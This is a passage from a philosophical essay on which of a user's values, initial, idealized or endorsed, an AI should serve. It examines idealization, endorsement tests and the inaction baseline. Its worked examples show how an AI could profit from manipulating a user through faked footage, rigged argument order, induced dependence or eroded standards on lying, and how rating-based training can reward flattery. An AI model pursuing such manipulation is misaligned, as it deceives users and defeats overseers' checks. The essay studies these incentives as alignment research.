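Rosati is more worried about personality. A timid woman can't fully appreciate a bold life while she remains timid, so her idealized self would have to take on a bold temperament, and then every other temperament needed to appreciate the other lives she could lead. After that, this adviser may have lost the outlook that made her the timid woman's adviser. Even if such a being is possible, the woman could reasonably ask why she should care what it wants.

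In terms of Paul's vampire case, the idealized person has in effect accepted Dracula's offer, and thousands of others.

One reply is that most decisions don't need this much knowledge. To choose between two ways of feeding a household, Ana's AI needs facts about farms and nutrition and some idea of what the meals would be like, but it doesn't need to know how she would find life as an astronaut. Rosati later suggested, in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), that what a person would want under certain ideal conditions bears on her good only if she would care about this fact while thinking clearly in the ordinary way. Idealization would then have to stop while the person still regarded the adviser as speaking for her.

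I think this largely works for a meal planner, but an AI that could reshape a society would have to consider lives that nobody has yet lived. Requiring the adviser to remain familiar also loses some of what the reply was meant to provide. The objection to anchoring was strongest for changes that a user has some reason to make but whose result the initial user can't fully appreciate. The more familiar the adviser must remain, the fewer of those changes the target can include.

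### Why ideal conditions should have authority

David Enoch (2005), in *Why Idealize?*, questions the use of ideal conditions in theories on which things are valuable because an idealized person would want them. Someone with good eyesight who is looking at an accurate clock is a good guide to the time, because there is a fact about what time it is, whatever anyone thinks, and good conditions help people get it right. On these theories there is no such independent fact about value, so their defenders can't justify the ideal conditions by saying that they help people find the right answer. Enoch suspects that philosophers add idealization mainly to avoid embarrassing results.

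In a well-known example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains gin, but it contains petrol. Sobel replies to Enoch in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that desires are for things as they really are, so we need accurate information to find out what they favour. This fits Williams's case well, since the man never wanted petrol.

Sobel's argument justifies correcting mistakes of fact, but the table includes much more. Vivid information can also distort someone's judgment. A mother who watched her child's heart operation in close-up might be too horrified to consent to it, and she would be wrong to trust that horror. The argument also doesn't explain why someone's desires should fit together, or why what they would want as the person they wish to be should override what they want now.

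Enoch's objection is less damaging to a design for an AI than to a theory of value. The designers need a target that the user has reason to accept, not an explanation of what makes things valuable. If Ana thinks her values shouldn't rest on ignorance, that is a good reason to remove her ignorance. But this justifies only as much idealization as her own standards support. Someone who believes in independent moral truths could justify a good deal more, since ideal conditions would help Ana discover them. It would then be unclear why the AI should serve idealized Ana's opinion of those truths when it could look for them directly.

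### Procedures that give different answers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was once drawn to the view that idealized attitudes determine value, but became less sure that they could have the authority people want from them. He points out that a robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its program would be easy to idealize, because we could make it cleverer and better informed and then check that the slot hadn't changed. People have no such slot. Their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and an idealization procedure is supposed to turn the tangle into a set of values. On this view, a person's true values are whatever the procedure produces, so we can't test the procedure by asking whether it preserved them.

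Suppose an altruist learns that reading a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no lies or bad logic. He regards it as a kind of brainwashing, but if he read it, he would say it had opened his eyes. A procedure that gives him all the relevant information presumably includes the novel, and it is hard to say whether leaving it out would protect his values or keep him ignorant.

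In a more extreme example, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants a universe full of tiny mirrored machines with patterns of light bouncing between them, and can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He could defer to it as someone who has understood what he can't, or decide that it has become an alien. By hypothesis, he would agree with it if he went through the same process of idealization, but he would still have to decide whether to trust that process.

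Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure for idealizing a person. The first is to look for a procedure that is best regardless of what the person thinks of it. Giving the person full information is the most plausible candidate, but no amount of information determines how a person should weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition, or whether a cool mood is better for judging than a passionate one.

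We could instead use the procedure the person favours now. But people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as about anything else, and their preferences may depend on which books they read last. This choice also makes their views about reflection infallible. If Joseph favoured a procedure in which he never hears the case against his religion, we couldn't say that he was making a mistake.

The remaining option is to use the procedure the person would choose after idealization, which is circular. We could avoid the circularity by accepting any procedure the person would endorse after undergoing it, but that test is far too easy to pass. Someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you endorse the brainwashing.

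Carlsmith concludes that our possible idealized selves are better understood as advisers than as a final authority. In his view, people at some point have to decide what to value, and no idealized self can do it for them. If he is right, the reply has a problem, because the actual user makes that decision later, after the designers have fixed the target. The idealized user can decide too, but may decide differently from one imagined reflection to the next.

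Defenders of idealization can hope that reasonable procedures converge or, failing that, accept some disagreement. Carlsmith accepts that his plausible idealized selves would probably agree on a lot. For example, none of them is likely to want to spend his life eating bricks. Some defenders of coherent extrapolated volition would also be happy with a random choice among the reasonable procedures, since most of the results would be far better than what people have now. That is a good answer to the claim that disagreement makes every outcome equally acceptable. It helps less with the objection to anchoring, which is mainly about contested changes, because the procedures are most likely to agree where the user's present values and the facts already clearly favor one direction.

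### The missing extrapolation in PreDCA

Kosoy's protocol infers a utility function from the way its user behaves. In a discussion of *PreDCA*, a summary of the protocol, a commenter complains that this gives the AI the values in a flawed human brain and not those the person would have if they were much smarter. The complaint starts from the probability that the protocol gives to each candidate utility function $U$:

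$$\Pr[U] \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi}\big[\,U(\pi) \ge U(\pi^*)\,\big]}$$

As before, $K(U)$ is the length of the function in bits, $\pi^*$ is the user's policy and $\pi$ is a random policy. Let $U_1$ measure happiness by certain chemical states of the brain, and let $U_2$ measure what people would mean by happiness after reflection. Putting everyone's brain in a vat and making it feel happy would score very high on $U_1$ but not on $U_2$. An ordinary person's behaviour promotes both about equally well, so the denominator is about the same for both. But $U_1$ is probably shorter, so it gets a higher probability.

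If $U_1$ takes 100 bits to write down and $U_2$ takes 130, then $U_1$ is about a billion times more probable ($2^{30}$), so the AI acts on $U_1$ and starts building vats.

But the protocol has access to the user's whole policy, including what the user would do if offered a vat. Many people would refuse, which is a mistake according to $U_1$ but makes sense under $U_2$. The commenter's assumption that the two functions fit equally well is plausible for everyday behaviour but less so for the whole policy. If the user would turn down enough such offers, $U_2$ could make up its 30-bit deficit.

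Whether it would do so depends on how much those refusals count. The formula compares policies by the expected utility they would bring about, so a response to a situation that almost never arises barely affects a policy's score, even if the policy contains the information. Since the protocol is informal, it doesn't yet specify how much weight such hypothetical situations would have.

The length penalty already idealizes the user somewhat, since it tends to leave out the user's slips, but it doesn't add conclusions the user has yet to reach. It also favours the crude $U_1$ over the subtler $U_2$.

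Telling mistakes from values is also difficult for a more general reason. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have shown that any behaviour fits several opposite interpretations. A person might be pursuing a goal $R$ perfectly, pursuing $-R$ and always choosing the worst option, or following fixed habits with no goal. All of these predict the same actions, and none is much more complicated than the others. Kosoy's score rules out the last two because it selects a goal that the person's policy achieves unusually well. But it must still determine which of the person's remaining oddities are errors.

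An AI could also use the policy to work out how Ana would respond to years of study and argument, and then infer what she would value afterwards. That would be real extrapolation, and access to the whole policy makes it possible in principle. But it differs from finding the function that best fits her behaviour, and someone would have to choose the course of study.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to discussions of AI alignment, objected to a proposal to learn someone's complete utility function by placing them in many virtual environments, with false memories of how they got there, and watching what they do. Dai argued that a person with different life experiences is a different person with different values, so the AI would be collecting the choices of many people and trying to fit one function to them all. Rohin Shah, who was writing about how AI systems might learn human values, agreed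 that if this is right, it counts against any scheme in which an AI maximizes a human's expected utility.

Shah's conclusion may be too strong. An AI could average over the different Anas, or serve only those whose lives had stayed close to the real Ana's. But it couldn't work out from Ana's policy which to do. PreDCA could therefore give an AI the material for extrapolating Ana's values, but the protocol as described doesn't extrapolate them.

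### What the AI can still gain

Suppose that the designers settle on a procedure anyway. Write $I$ for the procedure and $\theta_0$ for the initial user's state of mind, so that $I(\theta_0)$ is the idealized user's state of mind. The AI maximizes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{I(\theta_0)}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The AI can't change $\theta_0$, which lies in the past, or $I$, which the designers have already chosen, so manipulating the user still gives it no direct way to change its objective. If the idealized Ana would care about animals, the AI will follow V without waiting for the real Ana to change.

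The AI may still have reason to change the user as a means, as the unhappy poet showed for any single set of values. Idealization can make this worse. Suppose that Ana can overrule the AI, that idealized Ana would rate M at 2 and V at 12, and that real Ana is still happy with meat. If the AI leaves her alone, she will keep eating meat, for a score of 2. If it persuades her to switch, which subtracts 1 from the score, it gets 11. An AI anchored to her actual initial values would have no reason to persuade her, but this one does because it serves values that Ana doesn't hold yet.

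The AI doesn't intrinsically care whether the footage it uses is true or false. Idealized Ana probably does, and if she would object strongly enough to having her earlier self deceived, deception will score badly. But she also believes V is much better for the animals, and might think a small deception was worth it.

### Ana hears two arguments

The procedure also leaves a great deal to whoever designs it. Let $w$ be the weight that Ana gives to animals, from 0 under her initial values to 1 under the values she might come to hold. In between, the two plans are worth

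$$M: \; 10 - 8w \qquad\qquad V: \; 6 + 6w$$

V is better when $w$ is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

In her imagined reflection, Ana considers two arguments. The first is that pain is bad for a pig in the same way it is bad for a dog or for her, so her objection to cruelty should cover pigs. The second is that moral claims exist only between beings who can make and keep agreements, so kindness to animals is admirable but nobody owes it to them. Each argument moves her halfway from her current position to its conclusion. The argument about pain takes $w$ to $(1+w)/2$, and the argument about agreements takes it to $w/2$.

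| Order of arguments | $w$ after one | $w$ after both | Value of M | Value of V | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, then agreements | 1/2 | 1/4 | 8 | 7.5 | M |
| Agreements, then pain | 0 | 1/2 | 6 | 9 | V |

Ana ends up with the same information in both cases and makes no logical error in either, but the designer determines what she will eat by choosing what she hears last.

More reflection can help. If Ana goes through both arguments again in the order that led to M, $w$ rises to 5/8 and then falls to 5/16, which is just enough to favour V. In further rounds, $w$ never falls below 2/7 again. It approaches 1/3 if the argument about agreements always comes last and 2/3 if the argument about pain does. She never settles on one weight for animals, but both orders now give the same plan, which is the sort of convergence defenders of idealization hope for.

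This works only because of the figures, and because each argument keeps its full force when repeated. Most arguments lose force with repetition. If a second hearing had no effect on her, the two orders would keep producing different plans however long she reflected. So somebody has to decide how many rounds there are and how much a familiar argument should move her.

The designer could average the results over both orders, which gives M a value of 7 and V a value of 8.25. But the designer would still have to choose which arguments to include, and adding another good argument on either side could change the result. A designer with firm views about meat could keep adjusting the procedure until it gave the answer they wanted. Even without such views, they would unknowingly determine Ana's dinner by their choice of procedure.

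If the designers ask the AI for advice about the procedure before they fix it, the AI can affect its own target, which reopens the manipulation channel. The channel may stay open afterwards if the AI runs the reflection and chooses what Ana hears in it. Putting the argument about agreements first leads to a plan worth 9, and putting the argument about pain first leads to a plan worth 8, so the AI gains by picking the order that leads to V. It would gain more by dropping the argument about agreements and repeating the one about pain. After five repetitions, $w$ is 31/32 and V is worth about 11.8. The AI is again favouring whichever Ana is easiest to satisfy, and it can persuade an imagined Ana without losing the point it would lose by persuading the real one.

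The designers can prevent this by fixing the list of arguments in advance, or by having something else choose them by a rule that ignores the AI's score. But a list humans could write would fall well short of full information, and perhaps only the AI could compile a better one. Even an impartial list might include arguments that persuade people for bad reasons. Carlsmith discusses the idea that persuasion is suspect if the same method could have convinced the person of anything. Hypnosis would fail this test, but so might people's love for their home towns, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. A message that persuades only through its content would pass, even if it were a trick.

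### An answer that nobody can check

The AI can't run an ideal reflection in full, so it has to estimate the result. It has no more reason to fool itself about that result than to plant false records of the initial user. But its estimate could still be wrong, and if it tells Ana that she would prefer V after a thousand years of thought, neither she nor the designers can check.

This also makes the AI hard to train. Developers can reward an estimate only if it seems right to them or to the user as she is now. A system trained this way may learn to make estimates that people find convincing, and one way to do that is to change what people find convincing. The AI would then have a reason to influence the later user, because its training depended on her approval, even though its stated target was fixed in the past.

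Real Ana can still help an AI that is unsure what idealized Ana would value. Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that idealized Ana would share her initial values and an even chance that she would give full weight to animals, and that points mean the same in both cases. M then has an expected value of 6 and V has 9, so the AI follows V. Now suppose the AI can let Ana think first, and her conclusion has an 80% chance of matching that of her idealized self. If she favours V, the AI follows V, with an expected value of 10.8. If she favours M, it follows M, with an expected value of 8.4. The average is 9.6, compared with 9 if the AI doesn't wait for her conclusion.

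So the AI gains 0.6 in expected value by letting her make up her own mind. If it talked her into either view, her opinion would no longer be evidence, and the expected value would drop back to 9. A plain anchored AI that already knows her initial values has no such reason to avoid influencing her thinking.

The AI would also have a reason to make Ana's conclusion better evidence of what idealized Ana would conclude. If it could raise the chance that the two match to 95% by choosing her reading and arranging her visits to farms, the average would rise to 10.65, so it would accept a loss of up to about 1 point to manage her education. Her opinion also affects what the AI does only if the AI is unsure enough. If it is already 99% sure that idealized Ana would give full weight to animals, it will still be about 96% sure after real Ana thinks hard and decides in favour of meat, so it will follow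 V whatever she concludes.

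## Tests of endorsement: before the change, after it, and of how it came about

The designers of Ana's AI can question the real Ana, unlike the idealized one. They could have the AI serve her initial values and switch to new ones only if she approves of the change. A rule like this, called an endorsement test, needs no theory of what Ana would think under ideal conditions, and it seems to allow the changes that anchoring prevents. But her answer depends on when the designers ask her and what they ask about, so there are several possible tests.

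Designers can ask people whether they approve of a change in their values while they still hold their old ones (approval beforehand) or once they have changed (approval afterwards). Approval by every self lets an AI act only if every version of the person that could come about would like its plan at least as much as its doing nothing. Approval of the process concerns only how the change happened.

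Four people can serve as examples. Nina hates her compulsory mathematics lessons at first but loves the subject by the end of the year. Ruth thinks religion is wishful thinking, but after her father dies a neighbour takes her to church, and within a year she is devout. A sect locks Victor up, drugs him and keeps him awake until he adores its leader. Ana comes to care about animals over her year of reading and argument.

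| Change | Afterwards | Beforehand | By every self | Of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina's education | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes, unless it matters that she had to attend |
| Ruth's conversion | Passes | Fails | Fails | Depends on what the congregation did |
| Victor's brainwashing | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails only if more than his approval counts |
| Ana's change | Passes | Depends on how someone describes it to her | Depends on how well she would eat without the AI | Passes |

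### Approval afterwards

The idea that later approval can justify what someone did to you comes from the debate about paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see the sense in them. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a general theory on actual consent. According to Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Carter's conditions cover people who explicitly agreed beforehand, people who agree afterwards, and people who would agree if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

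Everyone in the table passes. Nina is glad of her lessons, Ruth thanks God for her neighbour, and Victor is probably more grateful than either.

Carter saw this difficulty, and her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), rejects consent that the interferer gained by "warping" the person's preferences, or that rests on missing information or a logical error. Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, reports a similar condition in Carter's later article, that the interference must not itself cause the consent. This condition excludes Victor, but it would also exclude Nina, who approves of her lessons because she loves mathematics and loves mathematics because of the lessons. To keep her and exclude him, we have to know which ways of producing approval count as warping, and we can't learn that from the approval itself.

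Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, tries to defend the idea by separating consent from gladness. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you later learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. You can be glad of what happened and still demand compensation for your wet belongings. For Chwang, consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up any such claim. This makes the test stricter in a useful way. Ana might be glad that she now cares about animals and still resent an AI that used faked footage to persuade her. If the designers asked her only how satisfied she was, they would miss that resentment.

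But Victor doesn't mind having been changed either. Chwang answers that brainwashing is partly a case of someone changing their mind, and that the opinion they held before the brainwashing counts for more. This works for Victor, who had a view of the sect before it took him, but not for a child who grows up in the sect and never had another view. It also can't explain why an ordinary upbringing is any better. Chwang accepts this and says the difference must lie in the causes, since brainwashing skips the person's own reasoning. He leaves it to others to say which causal routes are acceptable. So both Carter and Chwang set out to defend approval after the change, but end up relying on a test of how the change came about.

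The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same problem with nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without taking any option away. Nudges are usually defended on the grounds that they make people better off by their own judgment. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds this standard clear enough when people already had a definite preference or wanted help with self-control. The standard gives no unique answer when people would be content with the outcome of either of two opposite nudges, or when the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it.

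In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes the economist Robert Sugden's reply to Sunstein about a patient, Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation. Thomas will be happy with his decision whichever way his doctor nudges him, so any nudge that changes his decision makes him better off by his own judgment. Sugden doubts that the nudge changes what Thomas prefers, since the doctor may only be drawing Thomas's attention to the benefits. Even so, Thomas's later approval can't help the doctor decide which way to nudge him.

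Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the point to transformative experiences, where people might be happy with their choice either way. They think facts about welfare could sometimes settle the matter, but acknowledge serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared. Ruth could have become a contented atheist as easily as a contented believer. If she would approve of the change in either case, an AI that has to satisfy only this test can turn her into whichever one suits it.

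The final-reward objective produces the same behaviour, and Carroll and colleagues call it "carte blanche" for influence. They warn that training chatbots on people's ratings can teach a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Adding an approval requirement to an AI that serves Ana's final values does not change its scores. It still gets 11 by persuading her and 10 by leaving her alone. The persuaded Ana cares about animals, so she is pleased that somebody persuaded her, and the AI gets her approval without doing anything more. If it did have to work for her approval, it would do so as long as the work lowered its score by less than one point.

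Approval after the change also comes too late to guide the AI, so it has to act on a forecast of that approval. Chwang thinks a reasonable forecast is enough, as when a passer-by pulls a stranger back from an unsafe bridge. But the passer-by has only a few seconds with the stranger and can do little to make the forecast come true, whereas Ana's AI has years in which it could influence her to approve.

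### Approval beforehand

If the designers ask people before they change, Victor is safe, because he would have been horrified by the man he was about to become, and nothing the sect does to him later can alter that. Likewise, an AI can't gain the initial user's endorsement by influencing the later user.

Unfortunately, Nina and Ruth fail as well. Nina wanted to stop the lessons, and the old Ruth would have thought that grief had damaged the new one. Ana's result depends on which of two true descriptions of the coming year she hears. She will probably approve if she is told that she will read accurate books, see a farm for herself and talk things over with a friend, but she may well refuse if she is told that she will come to think a pig's suffering matters more than her dinner.

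Some people approve of a change in advance. Jane, the student in Callard's example, takes a music class because she wants to love music. Others try in advance to prevent a change of mind. Phipps-Morgan describes a dieter who asks a friend to stop her from overeating at a feast. At the feast, the dieter thinks it over carefully and concludes that dieting never suited her character. Phipps-Morgan argues that the friend should follow her new decision, because the ability to revise one's judgments is part of running one's own life.

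It is also hard to say which earlier moment should count. According to Chwang, the philosopher Joel Feinberg favoured the most voluntary decision, with earlier decisions perhaps taking precedence in a tie. Chwang tests this with a creature that is confused for all but five minutes of its life and happily wears a red hat. In its five lucid minutes, it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. Chwang isn't sure that anyone should obey. Designers who wait for Ana's clearest hour and fix her approvals then would be relying on Feinberg's view, which Chwang doubts.

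Even if Ana is asked at the right moment, requiring her approval beforehand freezes her standards for changing her values, as any fixed rule for revising them would. Suppose the initial Ana respects facts and arguments and dismisses feelings as sentimentality. At the farm she spends an afternoon with a sow and her piglets, and decides that watching them taught her something no book had. She has a new concern for animals and a new view of how people learn what matters. The concern fails the test because the initial Ana would have rejected the way she came by it. It would have passed if she had reached it from a book.

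The designers could let her standards develop by asking the current Ana before each step. Let $w$ be the weight she gives to animals, from 0 to 1, and suppose she would always accept a shift of up to 0.1, as something that happens to reasonable people, but refuse a larger one. Ten shifts could then take her from 0 to 1 with her agreement to each, even though the initial Ana would have refused the total change. She would also agree to ten shifts back to 0. An AI that gained from her reaching a particular value of $w$ could therefore get her there by proposing small enough shifts.

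If the designers collect all the approvals before the AI starts, it can't tamper with them, but it can still influence the user in ways she has approved. Suppose Ana has approved of accurate books and the AI chooses which ones she reads. If the new values she forms that way become its target, it still gains by persuading her. Advance approval therefore restricts the AI's methods without removing its reason to use them. Like anchoring, it also doesn't protect against earlier influences, since, as Chwang points out, someone can brainwash a person into consenting in advance as well as afterwards.

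### Approval by every self

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing between earlier and later selves. They call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, all of it judged by the person in cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. $\Theta$ contains every state the person could reach under some policy, including states they never end up in. The AI may follow a policy only if none of these selves would rather it had done nothing. Each self compares the policy with doing nothing on its own scale, so we don't have to assume that a point of reward means the same to the initial Ana as to the later one.

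As before, the meat plan M is worth 10 by Ana's initial values and 2 by the values that give weight to animals, while the meatless plan V is worth 6 and 12. Suppose that without the AI she would eat rather badly, which is worth 5 by both sets of values. V passes because both its values are above 5, but M fails because the changed Ana would score it at 2 and prefer to manage alone.

Now suppose she is a decent cook, and that doing nothing is worth 8 by both sets of values. M still fails with the changed Ana, and V now fails with the initial one, who scores it at 6. A lottery between the plans might seem a fair compromise. If the AI follows M with probability $p$ and V otherwise, the two Anas require

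$$6 + 4p \ge 8 \;\Rightarrow\; p \ge 0.5 \qquad\qquad 12 - 10p \ge 8 \;\Rightarrow\; p \le 0.4$$

No value of $p$ satisfies both conditions. Giving the lottery some chance of doing nothing doesn't help, because that shrinks each Ana's gain or loss without changing its sign. The AI therefore has to leave her kitchen as it is.

When doing nothing is worth 5, any lottery with $p$ up to 0.7 passes the test along with V, since the initial Ana gets at least 6 and the changed Ana at least 5. Carroll and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring Pareto efficiency, which means that no other permitted policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. This requirement doesn't decide between V and the lotteries, because the initial Ana prefers a higher $p$ and the changed Ana a lower one.

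This test does rule out persuading her. If the AI persuades Ana and follows V, the result is worth 5 to the initial Ana and 11 to the changed one. Each would value V one point more without the persuasion. The AI also has no incentive to change Ana to get a more lenient judge, because both Anas judge the plan whether or not she changes. None of the earlier tests removes that incentive. This one still allows influence that every self would welcome, such as teaching her to cook.

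The drawback is that the test often rules out any action by the AI. Carroll and colleagues find that doing nothing is the only policy that passes for both Bob and Diana, though many people would want the AI to keep conspiracy content away from Bob and nudge Diana to exercise. The test would also stop Nina's AI tutor from teaching her, since the Nina who hates mathematics would rather have no lessons. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all, but that seems the wrong conclusion for a mathematics tutor.

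One odd possible self can also block every plan. Suppose Ana could conceivably join a sect that forbids its members to eat anything a machine has planned. As a member, she would score every plan at 0, so V fails even when doing nothing is worth only 5. To exclude that self, the designers would have to decide that joining the sect would be a bad way to change, which is the kind of judgment Carroll and colleagues hoped to avoid.

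If the designers repeat the test, the AI may also be able to lower the standard. After five years of planned meals, Ana has forgotten how to shop and cook, and the score for doing without the AI has fallen to 1 by both sets of values. M now passes, because even the changed Ana scores it at 2. An AI that did better under M would have benefited from her dependence. The designers could prevent this by keeping the original score, but it would become less and less relevant to her actual choices.

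### Wanting the values one has

The remaining approach is to ask about the change itself. A simple version is to ask whether people want the values they now have. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, like the addict in Lewis's account of valuing, wishes he didn't want the drug. A willing addict has the same craving but is happy to be moved by it. For Frankfurt, the willing addict's desire belongs to him in a way that the unwilling addict's doesn't.

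Gerald Dworkin made a similar distinction part of his account of autonomy. As Phipps-Morgan retells his example, Odysseus has his men tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without drowning, and tells them to ignore him if he begs them to untie him. By ignoring his pleas, they respect what he thinks of his own desires. An AI could use this distinction to treat some changes as lapses. If Ana craved meat again but wished she didn't, the craving wouldn't count as a new value.

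This test works for people in conflict with themselves, but Victor has no such conflict. A competent sect gives him a love for the leader and also a wish to go on loving him. Gary Watson objected more generally in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are still only desires, so it isn't clear why they should have authority over the rest. Frankfurt accepted the result for cases like Victor's. In his view, if a person identifies with the desires he acts on, it doesn't matter how he came to identify with them.

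An AI designer can't ignore how a desire came about. If higher-level approval were enough, an AI that wanted to change Ana could pass the test by instilling both a new desire and a desire to have it.

### Learning how it happened

John Christman added a person's history to the account. According to *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. The judgment has to be minimally rational and free of self-deception and anything else that prevents reflection. In his later work, Christman asks whether people would feel alienated from a trait if they reflected on how they came by it. As an endorsement test, this means telling Ana how her values changed and asking whether she would now disown them.

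Nina learns that her teacher planned the year to make the subject attractive, and doesn't mind. Ana learns nothing new about her year. Ruth might discover that the congregation has a manual on befriending the recently bereaved. She could feel cheated and leave, or she could decide that God works through manuals too. The test gives different results for these two reactions, which seems right, since people who react so differently have different relationships to their faith.

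If the sect has left Victor unable to think about the drugs without panic, Christman's conditions exclude his approval. But Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), describes a manipulation that leaves the victim able to reflect. Beth is a gifted philosopher who enjoys a varied life and works less than her dean would like. The dean hires brainwashers, who study an extremely industrious colleague and give Beth the colleague's values overnight, without her knowledge. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy above nearly everything else, thinks her new priorities over, and endorses them wholeheartedly. Mele argues that the colleague is autonomous in living as she does and that Beth isn't, although their minds may not differ in any relevant way that morning.

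If someone tells Beth what happened, she may be shocked, but she may also be grateful, because she now thinks she used to waste her time. The brainwashers supplied the values she reflects with, but that alone doesn't show that she isn't free to reflect, since Nina also judges her schooling by values she got from it. Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life, and that she can't practically get rid of what they put there. Nina's teacher showed her proofs that she could check for herself. This difference is in the process, and it would remain if both of them approved or neither did.

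Andrew Franklin-Hall suggests another check in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, an article on dementia in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024). Mr. Amato used to care deeply about privacy and propriety, but now wanders half-dressed around his care home without minding. Franklin-Hall thinks it matters whether Mr. Amato can still understand what he used to value and why. If he can't, he hasn't revised the old value, and it remains his last authentic judgment, though the other, simpler things he cares about now also count.

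Under this test, an AI would switch to Ana's new values only if she could still explain what she saw in the old ones. Ana can do that easily. Victor may not be able to, if the sect has made his former life unthinkable to him. An AI couldn't get Ana through this test just by making her more enthusiastic about her new values, and it would have some reason to preserve her understanding of the old ones. But Beth also passes, since she remembers well why she used to take weekends off.

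An AI that needs Ana's new values to pass Christman's test can do better by damaging her attitude to lying than by persuading her honestly. Suppose honest persuasion lowers the value of the outcome from 12 to 11, while faked footage works much faster and lowers it only to 11.8. If Ana learns about the faking and disowns her new values, they don't count and the AI gains nothing. But suppose the AI can also convince her that a lie in a good cause is harmless, which lowers the value by another 0.5. She then hears the whole story and doesn't mind, and the AI scores 11.3. Full disclosure helps only while the AI can't change the standards by which the person judges what is disclosed.

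### Being able to turn back

Ammann's criterion relies less on what people think of the change. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she calls a change illegitimate if something significantly impedes the person's ability to determine and correct its course. Someone learning to love music can skip a concert, slow down or give up, but Victor can't leave the room. Some changes fall in between, as when a recommender system shapes the taste of someone who could switch it off but rarely thinks about it.

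Ana passes easily. Ruth passes if she can miss a few Sundays without losing all her friends. Nina is a harder case, because the law makes her go to school. We could say that schooling is legitimate because it leaves her better able to direct her later changes, but that would amend the criterion. The criterion also has trouble with changes that a person can't slow or reverse partway through. Saul fell to the ground on the road to Damascus and got up a Christian, with no chance to adjust the pace. A new parent can't try the change for a month and go back. Yet many people regard changes like these as the best things that ever happened to them.

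Ammann applies the criterion to AI assistants that have to predict what their users want. An assistant can become more accurate by learning about a user's tastes or by making those tastes simpler. It might narrow someone's taste in food until they predictably ask for a burger and fries and lose interest in trying new dishes. This could happen without malice, because the system is only improving its measured performance.

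A commenter on the essay objects that such systems don't always make people more predictable. An AI might do better with a user whose wishes keep changing within a range where almost anything pleases them. The commenter also thinks that blaming profit-seeking firms understates the problem, because even well-meaning developers would have to write down which changes are legitimate, and they would make some mistakes. A system trained over many steps would then find the changes that score well under the written rules, whether or not anyone would call them legitimate.

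The ability to turn back, for example, seems harder to fake than approval because it concerns what a person can do, not how they feel. But a developer has to measure it somehow, perhaps by checking that the user always has a button that stops the influence. An AI can leave the button in place and remove the wish to press it. People who can't stop scrolling through videos already have such a button. To avoid counting them as able to turn back, the developer would have to ask whether they would want to stop if they thought about it clearly, which again relies on their approval.

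### Rules for models in use

AI companies already have to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation in the published rules for their models. The constitution that Anthropic released for its model Claude in January 2026 distinguishes them mainly by method. Claude may try to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also treats influence as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it or the person would be upset to learn about it. This is close to Christman's test, except that Claude has to apply it in advance by predicting the person's reaction. The constitution uses a different test for reliance on Claude, accepting the kinds of reliance that people would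 endorse on reflection.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on whose purpose the influence serves. The model must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering here includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and selective emphasis, which can mislead people without false statements.

The two approaches would differ if Ana's AI showed her accurate, upsetting footage of a farm because she would be easier to satisfy once she cared about animals. Anthropic's list of methods would allow the footage, though the AI might not want to disclose why it chose that evening to show it. Under OpenAI's rule, the AI's reason for showing it would be enough to make it unacceptable. If Ana had asked to see the footage, both companies' rules would presumably allow it. Neither document rewards a model for the values a user ends up with, so a model that followed the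 rules perfectly would have nothing to gain from changing them.

Getting a model to follow these rules is difficult. Developers train models to do so largely by grading their output, and the graders, whether people or other models, see the conversation but not the purpose behind it. Skilful steering can look just like honest help, especially if the user ends the conversation pleased. To the extent that graders judge by how satisfied everyone seems, training rewards approval after the change, which is the test that Victor passes.

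## Counting only change the AI did not influence

An AI can often influence what Ana thinks of a change in her values, so tests based on her endorsement are hard to protect from that influence. Designers could instead look only at what caused the change. The AI would then serve the values Ana would have developed if it had done nothing, and this hypothetical history is called the inaction baseline. If she comes to care about animals only because the AI showed her a film, it keeps serving her old values, but if she would have come to care about them anyway, it serves her new ones.

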